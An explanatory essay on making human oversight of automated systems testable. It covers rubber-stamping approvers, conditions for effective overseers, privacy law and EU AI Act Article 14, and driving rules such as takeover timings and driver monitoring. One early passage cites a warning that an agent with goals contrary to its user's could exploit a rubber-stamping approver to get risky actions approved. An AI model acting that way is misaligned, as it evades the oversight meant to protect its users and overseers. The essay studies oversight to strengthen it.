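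A landmine also belongs near the top of the scale, because it explodes under enough pressure and no one approves or vetoes the explosion. Yet it is a very simple device that can't tell a soldier from a child, so a high level doesn't imply an intelligent machine. In Bradshaw and colleagues' terms, a landmine has a great deal of self-directedness and hardly any self-sufficiency.

A landmine and a missile in flight could get the same autonomy rating, but the judgment behind the mine has to stay correct for much longer. The soldier who laid it may have been right that only enemy troops would cross the field that month, but a farmer might walk there ten years later.

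The third case is an approver who accepts every proposal. She nominally works at step 5, but apart from the delay, the results are the same as if the machine acted alone. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an unsolved problem at their approver level, and warn that an agent with goals contrary to its user's could exploit it to get risky actions approved. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* sets conditions for operators and states that one who cannot meet them "is not oversight and should not be counted as such".

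Still, a record without refusals doesn't prove that she is careless. If the machine makes an error in one of every 1,000 proposals, there is about an 82 percent chance that 200 proposals contain no errors, and in that case a careful approver would also accept them all. For 5,000 proposals, that chance falls below 1 percent, so if she has accepted all of them, she has almost certainly missed an error. Her level is the same in both cases, so evidence of her care has to come from the machine's error rate and from what she does when an error reaches her.

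### What a level needs before anyone can test it

Suppose a company requires the agent that pays its invoices to work at the approver level, with a person signing off on every payment. An agent that showed each payment on a screen for one second and waited for a click would comply. The company has to add four things to make the level a test that the agent and its approver could fail.

A testable standard first needs to specify operating conditions, such as payments of up to $10,000 to existing suppliers. Otherwise testers can't know which cases to include, and they might treat good results on routine bills as evidence about large transfers to strangers. The certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would meet part of this need, because each certificate applies only to a specified agent and environment.

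The company also needs to state the intervention window, which is the time the approver has to stop a mistaken payment. If she sees the payments at noon and the bank sends them at five, she has five hours, but if the bank sends each payment as soon as she clicks, she can't stop it after clicking. Testers can compare the window with the time a trained person needs to check an invoice.

The company could also test the approver's competence by planting wrong payments among real ones, as the bank could with its clerks.

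The last addition is the amount of harm the company will tolerate. Suppose it accepts two wrong payments in every 10,000 and the agent proposes twenty. The approver must stop eighteen, or 90 percent. If a new version proposes only four, she must stop two, or 50 percent. In general, the share she must stop is one minus the ratio of the tolerated error rate to the agent's error rate.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a related approach, in which developers use an agent's performance data to decide when to relax approval requirements. The company would need data from the kinds of payment the agent will actually handle. If the agent made four errors per 10,000 payments in testing but makes twenty in use, an approver who catches half of them will let through ten wrong payments, five times as many as the company decided to tolerate.

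## When a human's part in a decision counts

An approver can stop nine in ten wrong payments only if she understands the agent that proposes the payments, sees the facts that would reveal a mistake, has time to consider them, has the authority to change the result, and has a reason to use that authority. If any of these is missing, her part in the decision may be only a formality.

### Five conditions that can fail separately

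The bank clerk who approves or refuses proposals to freeze accounts might see a score of 99 and think there is a 99 percent chance that a thief has taken over the account. The score actually means that the account looks riskier than 99 percent of accounts. If thieves have taken over one account in a thousand, then nine in ten of the accounts in the riskiest 1 percent are safe, even if every stolen account is among them. This clerk may have the full file, plenty of time, the power to refuse and good intentions, but she doesn't understand the system. The bank could find this out by asking its clerks what a score means and which kinds of customer the software tends to get wrong.

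Another clerk understands the software perfectly but lacks information. Her screen shows only the data the software used for its score, and she can't open the database that contains the customer's message about a trip to Peru. However carefully she reads the screen, she will probably repeat the software's mistake. To measure how often the screen shows enough to catch a mistake, the bank could give experts the same screen, with no time limit, for a set of freezes that later proved mistaken. If the experts recognize only 60 percent of the mistakes, the bank can't expect its clerks to do much better.

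A clerk can have the whole file but too little time to judge it. At 360 proposals an hour, for example, the clerk has ten seconds for each. The useful indicator compares the time trained clerks need to reach the right answer with the time they have at the busiest hour of the week. A monthly average would hide a surge of proposals on a Friday afternoon.

A clerk lacks authority if the account freezes at once and her "refuse" button only sends a note that a supervisor reads the next morning. The bank can count how many refusals change the outcome before the customer suffers any harm. It can also press the button in a trial to see whether it stops the freeze.

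The last condition, that the reviewer has a reason to refuse mistaken proposals, is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a bank clerk reviews proposals to freeze customers' accounts, and has to write a two-page report for each refusal but nothing for an approval. She could lose her job if she lets a thief through, but nobody records the innocent customers whose accounts she freezes. Even if she meets every other condition, she has no reason to refuse a mistaken proposal. The bank could compare the consequences she faces for each kind of error, or stop requiring the report for a month and see whether clerks refuse more of the mistaken proposals.

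These conditions are a minimum. A clerk could meet all five and still be bad at spotting stolen accounts, so the bank would also have to measure her detection rate, the share of the software's errors that she notices.

### Responsible people and responsive systems

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give the most developed account of what makes an overseer effective. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. Their answer has four parts:

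- Causal power: some action open to the overseer would make a relevant difference.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation to choose that action.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide on an action and carry it through.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

On their account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the result. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions.

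The clerk's understanding and information fall under epistemic access, her authority under causal power, and her reason to refuse under fitting intentions. Time is not listed separately because too little of it can cause several kinds of failure. An overseer with only a few seconds may not learn enough, and one who has only a split second to override may not press the button in time. But no minimum time applies to every case. Sterz and colleagues count it as a real decision when a worker reflexively hits a robot's stop button just before the robot would injure someone.

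Self-control covers cases that the five conditions miss. A clerk who has been awake for thirty hours may have ten minutes for each file but be unable to use them. Supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles could be so dull that a normal person's mind would wander.

The conditions also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment involving a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those with one. The experiment measured what people felt, not how well they oversaw anything, but it suggests that taking away an overseer's authority may also weaken her sense that the result is her concern. Intentions are harder to design for. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions from overseeing badly, but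 argues that more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

An older account, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018), starts from the system instead of the overseer. It sets two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, intended to prevent "responsibility gaps", in which a machine does harm and nobody is responsible. The tracking condition requires that the system be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions always be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating it who understands what it can do and appreciates their own responsibility for it.

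Both accounts count a landmine that kills a farmer as a failure, but for different reasons. The soldier who laid it wanted to stop enemy troops, but the mine cannot respond differently to a farmer, so it fails the tracking condition. It could still meet the tracing condition if the soldier knew what mines do and accepted responsibility for this one. Sterz and colleagues count it as a failure because nobody has the causal power to stop the explosion.

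The accounts lead to different conclusions about the Air Force system that takes control of an aircraft about to hit the ground. A pilot who has blacked out has no self-control, so he is not an effective overseer. But the aircraft does what he would have wanted, and investigators could trace its behavior to engineers who understood it, so Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven could count the aircraft as under meaningful human control.

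The reverse can happen too. If a university's admissions software ranks applicants by a trait unrelated to merit, and a diligent overseer corrects every ranking, Sterz and colleagues would call her effective. The software fails tracking by itself, although it might pass when combined with the overseer. Sterz and colleagues also give the example of a racist overseer who pushes applicants of color down the list. She would fail for lack of fitting intentions, but she might still pass the tracing condition, because a responsible person would be easy to find.

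A regulator could test all of these conditions, but each needs different evidence. To test tracking, engineers could change a fact that should matter, such as whether civilians stand near a simulated target, and see whether the system behaves differently. To test tracing, an inspector could pick ten past decisions, ask the organization who was responsible for each, and question those people about the system. To test the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues, a regulator would need evidence about the overseer at work. None of these tests supplies a threshold, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" vague, treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and set aside the question of how much is enough in a given context.

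### Human involvement as a legal boundary

Under several privacy laws, whether a decision counts as automated depends on human involvement. California's rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. The state's privacy agency approved the rules in July 2025, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler expected them to take effect from January 2026 (*Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope*).

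According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, the rules define human involvement by three requirements. The reviewer must know how to interpret the technology's output, review and analyze that output and weigh it with other information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A clerk who sees only a name and an "approve" button would fail the second requirement because she has no other information to weigh.

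This definition is close to a usable test because an inspector can look for evidence of each part separately. A quiz could show whether reviewers can interpret a score, and a trial refusal could show whether they have authority. It is harder to establish from documents whether they analyze the output. The definition doesn't mention time or motive, so a business that gave its reviewers too many cases might argue that it had complied as long as they looked at each one.

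Businesses have a good reason to make that argument, because a tool with enough human involvement falls outside the definition and they escape the duties attached to it. National Law Review calls this the "human involvement" exception. Under such a law, a weak reviewer lets errors through, and her presence can also deprive people of the protections they would have had if the business had admitted that the decision was automated.

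Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* draws the same boundary with less detail. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organization must tell them about it and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. The act doesn't define "meaningful" and only requires people applying the test to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Profiling is automated evaluation of a person, such as predicting how well they would do a job.

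The act lets a minister specify, with Parliament's approval, cases that do or don't count as meaningful human involvement. Britain could begin with an open-ended standard and add rules as cases accumulate. This is one way to answer the objection that drafters can't foresee everything.

The same act sets a much lower bar for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A clerk with ten seconds and an "approve" button has that opportunity, though a court applying the general test could still find that her involvement wasn't meaningful.

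The new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, *Automated decision-making*, 2026). The following month the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK privacy regulator, published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which will inform a statutory code of practice. The guidance was still a draft in August. It treats human involvement as meaningful when someone actively reviews a decision before it takes effect (Arnold & Porter, *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026). The code will carry more weight than the guidance because courts will have to take it into account.

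According to Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon*, the regulator's report on recruitment found that many organizations claimed to have human review, which would take them outside the restrictions, but that the review was often inconsistent, superficial or unevenly applied. Applicants did not know that automated decisions were part of the process.

The EU's highest court has also looked beyond whether a person is formally involved. CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. EU privacy law restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means. SCHUFA produced only the scores, and banks decided on the loans. The court nevertheless held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on the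 German court's description of lenders' practice, in which a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The privacy lawyer Ruth Boardman points out that the legal duty therefore falls on the agency as well as the lender (*CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*).

Under the SCHUFA ruling, the legal outcome depends partly on how the overseer behaves, which a regulator can check from records. If a bank refused 990 of 1,000 applicants with poor scores, its officers would have trouble arguing that the score was only one factor.

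Such a record doesn't prove carelessness, though, just as it doesn't for the approver who never refuses. If the score were right about 99 percent of those applicants, the bank would have to look at what its officers did with the other ten. "Almost all" also doesn't set a threshold, and it is unclear how a court would treat a bank that followed poor scores 80 percent of the time.

### Article 14 and the two-person check

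The EU AI Act, by contrast, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. A company must meet this requirement even if a person is already involved in the decision. The European Commission's *Article 14* page has the current text, which the 2026 amendments left unchanged.

Its first two paragraphs require providers, the companies that supply the systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The third paragraph adds the open-ended requirement that oversight be "commensurate" with risk, autonomy and context. A provider can build oversight measures into the product, identify measures for the organization using it to carry out, or do both.

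The fourth paragraph lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions and other anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the act describes as a tendency to rely too much on the system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
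- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

Article 14 covers understanding and authority well, and information in part. Sterz and colleagues point out that it mentions the system's output but not its input, although an overseer may need to know what data went in to see that the result is wrong. They also find little in it about whether overseers have fitting intentions. The article doesn't explicitly mention time either. A provider could supply an excellent interface to a bank that then sends each clerk 360 proposals an hour. A separate article requires the bank to give its overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A court might read "support" to include enough time, but the bank could dispute that.

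The fifth paragraph sets a rule for remote biometric identification systems, such as software that compares faces in a street camera's images with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. An inspector can check whether at least two people recorded a decision before anyone acted.

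Requiring the reviewers to check a match separately matters as much as requiring two of them. Suppose each reviewer misses one false match in five. If their errors are independent, both will miss only one in 25. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the pair will miss one in five, the same as the first reviewer alone. Real reviewers probably fall in between, since two careful people can make the same mistake about a lookalike. The act's recitals, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also allow one of the two to be the system's operator, who may already have started to believe the match.

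The two-person rule adds to the standard but doesn't replace it. Officials still have to judge what competence is "necessary", and two confirmations might not be commensurate with the risk if both reviewers are badly trained. The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it doesn't apply if it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. In these fields, a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

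None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) text shows that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Most systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

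The same regulation softened a general duty to train staff. Companies must now support their staff's "AI literacy", but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 14 still requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand it.

A technical standard is supposed to fill in the details. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of the European draft on human oversight, has sections on the time available to react, overloaded overseers, and cases where real-time intervention is technically impossible. It also covers testing for automation bias, limits on residual risk (the harm that remains after the overseer has done their part), and ways to keep reviewers of biometric matches independent. Several of these address gaps in Article 14, especially the lack of any reference to time.

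The public could comment on the draft until 7 October 2026, according to DIN. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the human oversight standard as still under development and the quality management standard as finished. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure to speed up their work on AI. If the response to a draft is positive, they can skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next edition. This would give companies a standard to follow sooner, but the first edition could contain weaknesses that reviewers had already pointed out.

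Following the finished standard would create only a presumption that a company complies. Sterz and colleagues explain that if there were a dispute, a court would still have to decide whether the oversight was effective.

### Compliance on paper

Ben Green of the University of Michigan doubts that better definitions will solve the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), he surveyed 40 policies and argued that people are unable to perform the oversight these policies expect of them, and that the policies can make flawed algorithms look legitimate. An agency that buys a bad algorithm can defend it by pointing to the official who reviews its output, and can easily blame that official if something goes wrong.

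In an opinion article excerpted in Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), Green also warns against presenting even "meaningful" human involvement as an antidote to the harm algorithms do. This is a serious concern for California's definition. A reviewer could know how to read a score, consider other information and have full authority, and still accept most of the software's mistakes because it is usually right. Organizations often buy these systems because people make too many errors, so it is ironic to ask people to catch the systems' errors.

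Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. In some studies, operators did catch automated systems' errors. Other research has improved accuracy by dividing the work between software and people. In one method, the software proposes a set of answers that has a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the set has only one answer, the software decides; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, people made more accurate decisions when choosing from such a set.

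This shows that oversight can work, but not that a given agency's oversight does. As Sterz and colleagues describe Green's remedy, agencies should have evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so. The two positions are compatible, and both imply that overseers should be tested.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, consider how inspectors might do this under Article 14. A checklist could ask whether someone has told the overseers about automation bias, whether they have had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. It would be cheap, but a company could tick every box without its overseers catching any errors. The alternative is to watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly. The difference is easiest to see item by item:

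| Article 14 requires that overseers can | Possible evidence on paper | Possible evidence from a test |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits | A training certificate | They predict which kinds of case the system gets wrong |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A signed notice about it | They still catch a planted mistake after weeks of correct outputs |
| Interpret the output | A manual that explains the score | They explain what sample scores do and don't mean |
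| Override the output | An "override" button | Their overrides take effect before any harm |
| Stop the system | A stop button | They notice a simulated fault and halt the system in time |

Langer and colleagues note that testing takes expertise in research methods, that results from one setting may not carry over to another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat a test after the software or staff changes. Some goals also lack an agreed right answer. For example, inspectors can't easily measure whether overseers catch unfair hiring recommendations when definitions of fairness conflict.

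The same paper proposes combining the methods, for example by running an empirical test when a checklist gives unclear results. That trigger would miss some of the worst cases. A system could clearly pass the checklist because the clerk overseeing it has a training certificate and a working "refuse" button, even if the clerk has only ten seconds for each file. It would be safer to use a checklist only to fail systems, not to pass them. An inspector can reject a system without an experiment if overseers have no way to override its output. If they do have a way, somebody still has to find out whether they use it when they should.

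Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, a company could claim after the fact that almost any arrangement was the best possible one. This would be harder if the company had to record, before using the system, who would review the output, how long they would have, and what result would count as failure. Providers could do much of the testing. If a hundred banks buy the same software, its provider could measure once how long a trained clerk needs to review a typical file, and each bank would then have to show that its own clerks get that long.

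## How driving rules divide the task between person and machine

Driving regulators have already specified some of what Article 14 leaves undefined. Their rules set how many seconds a person gets to take over from a machine, which signs show that the person is ready, and what the car must do if nobody responds. Much of this work builds on J3016, a scale from the engineering association SAE International that sorts driving systems into six levels.

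### The six SAE levels

A system's level depends on who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road, who acts as the fallback when something goes wrong, and under what conditions the system works.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver, though the car may warn or brake briefly | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
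| 1 | Car does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Car does both | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Car | Car | A person, when the car asks | Limited |
| 4 | Car | Car | Car | Limited |
| 5 | Car | Car | Car | Anywhere a person could reasonably drive |

At level 2, a driver on a quiet highway may not need to steer or use the pedals, but they must still watch for hazards the car misses, such as a stopped truck. The biggest change for the driver comes at level 3, where they can stop watching the road but must take over on request. At level 4, they can sleep because the car must bring itself to safety. However, it only drives itself on the roads and in the weather its maker designed it for.

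SAE International clarified the distinction between levels 3 and 4 because it had confused people. *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists this clarification among the main changes, along with new terms for people who support a car remotely. The revised text, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), dates from April 2021, and SAE does not appear to have replaced it.

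The maker declares the level, which describes what the system is designed to do. Two cars could steer themselves through the same town equally well, but one would be level 2 because its maker tells the driver to keep watching, and the other level 4 because its maker doesn't. J3016 also sets no safety threshold, so a shuttle that crashed every week could still be correctly labeled level 4.

Makers also have a reason to declare a low level of automation. The EUR-Lex version of UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, states that such systems never replace the driver, so the driver remains responsible for controlling the car. A company that calls its system level 2 can therefore sell a car that does nearly all the driving while the customer is responsible for its mistakes.

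### Ten seconds to take over

Regulators had to add numbers to turn a level into a requirement that a car can fail. *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) did this for automated lane keeping systems, which hold a car in its lane and control its speed for long periods without the driver's help. These are SAE level 3 systems, and they may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations (2020) treaty record. It first limited these systems to 60 kilometers an hour, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130.

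When the car reaches something it can't handle, it must signal the driver to take over, which the regulation calls a transition demand. If the problem is known in advance, such as a highway exit, the signal must come early enough for the car to stop beforehand if nobody responds. If the problem is unexpected, such as missing lane markings, the signal must come as soon as the car detects it. Any film playing on the car's own display must stop when the signal is given.

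The warning must become more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", no earlier than 10 seconds after the first request to take over. It switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop, normally at no more than 4 meters per second squared. A car that can change lanes by itself may have to pull over to a safer place first. If the car or its driving system has a severe failure, it can start to stop without waiting.

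At 130 kilometers an hour, a car covers about 360 meters in 10 seconds. Braking at the normal limit takes another 9 seconds and about 160 meters. If the driver doesn't answer the request, the car therefore takes at least 19 seconds and more than half a kilometer to stop, unless it slows down while it waits. At 60 kilometers an hour, the same sequence takes about 14 seconds and 200 meters.

The regulation also defines when a driver counts as available. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened, and the car must issue a transition demand, asking them to take over, if they leave the seat for more than a second or unbuckle the belt. The car must also have detected at least two separate signs in the last 30 seconds that the driver could respond, such as blinking, open eyes, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or use of the car's controls. Otherwise, it must warn the driver immediately,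 and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand.

Suppose a driver gives both signs and falls asleep a moment later. The car could take 30 seconds to detect this, warn for 15 and wait another 10, so 55 seconds might pass before it began to stop. A good eye camera would detect sleep sooner, and the regulation allows the car to determine at any time that the driver is unavailable. But a car that took the full 55 seconds could still comply.

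A stricter test applies to a driver who tries to take back control. The car must check whether the driver is attentive, meaning they are looking mainly at the road ahead or the mirrors, or have turned their head toward the driving task. This prevents a dozing driver from taking over by slumping against the wheel, but a driver can pass the check without understanding why the car asked for help.

An inspector can check almost all of this with a stopwatch and a person pretending to be asleep. The rule's most useful feature may be that the car must be able to handle its overseer's failure. The bank clerk's proposals lapse if she does nothing, and a car on a highway needs an equivalent default, though stopping in a traffic lane carries its own risks.

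### A careful and competent driver, with and without numbers

Regulation 157 also sets a standard for the car's own driving. The system may not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. An annex offers guidance on what "preventable" means by simulating a "competent and careful human driver". In the simpler of its two models, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognize the danger, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and 0.6 seconds more to reach full braking, a deceleration of about three quarters of that due to gravity.

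These figures allow an inspector to sort near misses into pass and fail. If an automated car is traveling at 60 kilometers an hour and another car moves into its lane at 40, the simulated driver would close the gap by about 6 meters before starting to brake, and by roughly another 4 before matching the other car's speed. If the gap was 12 meters when the danger became visible, the automated car should have avoided the crash. If it was 8, the crash counts as unpreventable under the model, although the annex says machines are expected to prevent some crashes a human could not.

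The model covers only three highway situations: a car cutting in, a car leaving the lane and revealing something ahead, and a car braking suddenly. City driving involves far more situations, and regulators have mostly stopped trying to list them.

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted a much broader regulation on automated driving systems, including fully driverless ones. The regulation requires these systems to be at least as safe as a competent human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Under a United Nations notice (2026), countries have six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation will then take effect unless more than a fifth of them do. The United States, Canada and China belong to a separate agreement with a parallel text. Under that agreement, each country decides whether to bring the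 rules into its own law, as NHTSA, the US road safety agency, explains in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new regulation depends less on strict tests with pass marks than on how a manufacturer manages safety and monitors its cars after launch. Each manufacturer must also submit a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The regulation mainly tests process and shifts much of the work of defining a competent driver to the manufacturer.

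In May, Britain proposed using official guidance to ask manufacturers to explain how they define and apply the standard. The proposal, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would allow one company to use a simulated driver and another a list of good behaviors. Two companies could therefore pass under different definitions of the standard, but an inspector could at least challenge specific points in their written explanations.

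British law makes the same comparison. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a *Statement of safety principles* (2024) that aims for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport published a draft in June 2026, in *Automated vehicles* (2026), and the consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The draft sets "equivalent" safety as the minimum.

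Careful and competent drivers are better than average ones, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. But the Department for Transport rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Britain has too few driverless cars to produce statistically meaningful results, crash rates differ between types of road, and crash figures become available only after officials have had to decide whether to allow a car on the road. The draft instead lists ten principles, most of them about behavior, such as responding to hazards early and interacting safely with vulnerable road users.

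The department is right about timing, but its principles leave much to the assessor's discretion because they don't set thresholds for "early" and "safely". The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete benchmark for lane keeping systems. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone skilled enough to enter the training program for driving examiners. Britain's driving test agency has similarly adapted its examiners' assessment framework for automated cars. Examiners pass and fail human drivers without using crash statistics, so their method may transfer better than statutory wording.

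The British draft deliberately leaves out the moment when a car hands control back to a person, which other rules will cover. Experiments suggest this moment deserves a lot of attention.

### Drivers with little to do

In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) asked 32 drivers in a simulator to take over either five or seven seconds before a hazard. The drivers with five seconds decided faster but generally handled the situation worse. A system that measured only how quickly people took the wheel would have scored them higher than the drivers with seven seconds.

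Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019) and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. People took longer when they were holding a device or doing something else that needed their eyes, and less time when the situation was urgent. Ten seconds is well above that average, but a safety rule also has to cover slow drivers. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people resume control in a simulator when nothing urgent was happening, and their times ranged from about 2 to about 26 seconds. Some of the slowest may have seen no reason to hurry. Still, under Regulation 157, a driver who took 26 seconds could find the car already braking or stopped.

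All of these drivers received a request to take over. A level 2 driver may not get one, because the car may not detect its own mistake.

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested this situation on a track in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. After about 30 minutes of highly reliable automated driving, the car in front moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not respond. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told some of them about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) crashed into the object while looking at it.

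This is close to a seeded-error test of the overseer. The drivers had the information, the authority and, by most standards, enough time to act. They seem to have expected the car to handle the object because it had handled everything else for half an hour. A few minutes of poor automation might have kept them more alert, so making a system more reliable may make the driver a less dependable fallback. According to the text of Regulation 171 on EUR-Lex, drivers may supervise a system less as it gets better.

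Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had a similar cause. An Uber test car hit her as she walked a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. The software recognized that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, and Uber had programmed a one-second delay at that point to avoid braking for false alarms.

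A safety operator sat behind the wheel to catch this kind of mistake, but she had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her more slowly. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, which were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and failure to guard against automation complacency, the gradual loss of attention that comes with supervising a machine that usually works.

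Uber had reduced its crews from two people to one a few months earlier. A camera recorded the operator's face, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, so the company relied heavily on the operator's attention. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

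The car also shows how little a declared level reveals during testing. Under J3016, a car designed for level 4 remains level 4 while a test driver supervises it. The label would have meant that the car needed no human fallback, even though its test driver was the only fallback available.

### What driver monitoring can detect

One remedy for inattention is to monitor drivers continuously, which carmakers do with sensors in the steering wheel, cameras pointed at the face, or both. In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, rated the safeguards in 14 partial automation systems, including how well they monitored drivers. It rated one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor.

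Better monitoring changes what drivers do, but they also adapt to it. In another 2024 study, the IIHS had 14 people drive a Tesla for a month with its Autopilot assistance system. Over more than 12,000 miles on Autopilot, they triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention. After the first week, warnings escalated 64 percent less often because drivers learned to respond before the next stage. Many went back to other activities soon after responding. A regulator looking only at escalations would have concluded that the drivers were becoming more attentive.

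Regulators are now working out what counts as looking in the right place. The draft of the new UN regulation includes a gaze criterion, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a proposal to define the relevant area as a set of zones: the mirrors, side windows, windshield and instrument display. Depending on the situation, the driver might have to look at one zone or several. This is stricter than checking whether the driver's eyes are open, and it suits a driver who needs to change lanes while taking over.

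But even a perfect record of gaze would have missed the problem on the test track, where drivers hit an object they were looking at. Gaze shows whether information could have reached the driver. To find out whether the driver would act on it, a carmaker has to observe what drivers do when the automation fails, and it can't safely put garbage bags in front of its customers. It could run trials on a track or in a simulator, with ordinary drivers, after a long period of uneventful automation. It could then use cameras in customers' cars to check that they watch the road about as closely as the people in the trials did.

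The European road safety group ETSC objects more broadly to hands-free assistance in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*. It argues that drivers keep full legal responsibility while the system turns them into passive supervisors, a job people do badly. Monitoring drivers may reduce that problem, but they are still responsible for errors that come without warning.

### Cars without a driver

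Waymo, Alphabet's taxi company, has removed the driver altogether. Its latest comparison covers more than 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco through June 2026. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or worse, regardless of fault.

The first figure corresponds to 841 fewer crashes. Waymo had about 185, while human drivers would have had roughly 1,025 over the same distance. That is about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.8 for human drivers. Serious crashes are much rarer. In the figures up to March 2026, Waymo reported 47 fewer of them, a 94 percent reduction, which implies it had about three where human drivers would have had fifty. With so few, bad luck could easily have doubled Waymo's number, though the reduction would still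 have been 88 percent. Deaths are rarer still, so proving a difference in them takes far more driving.

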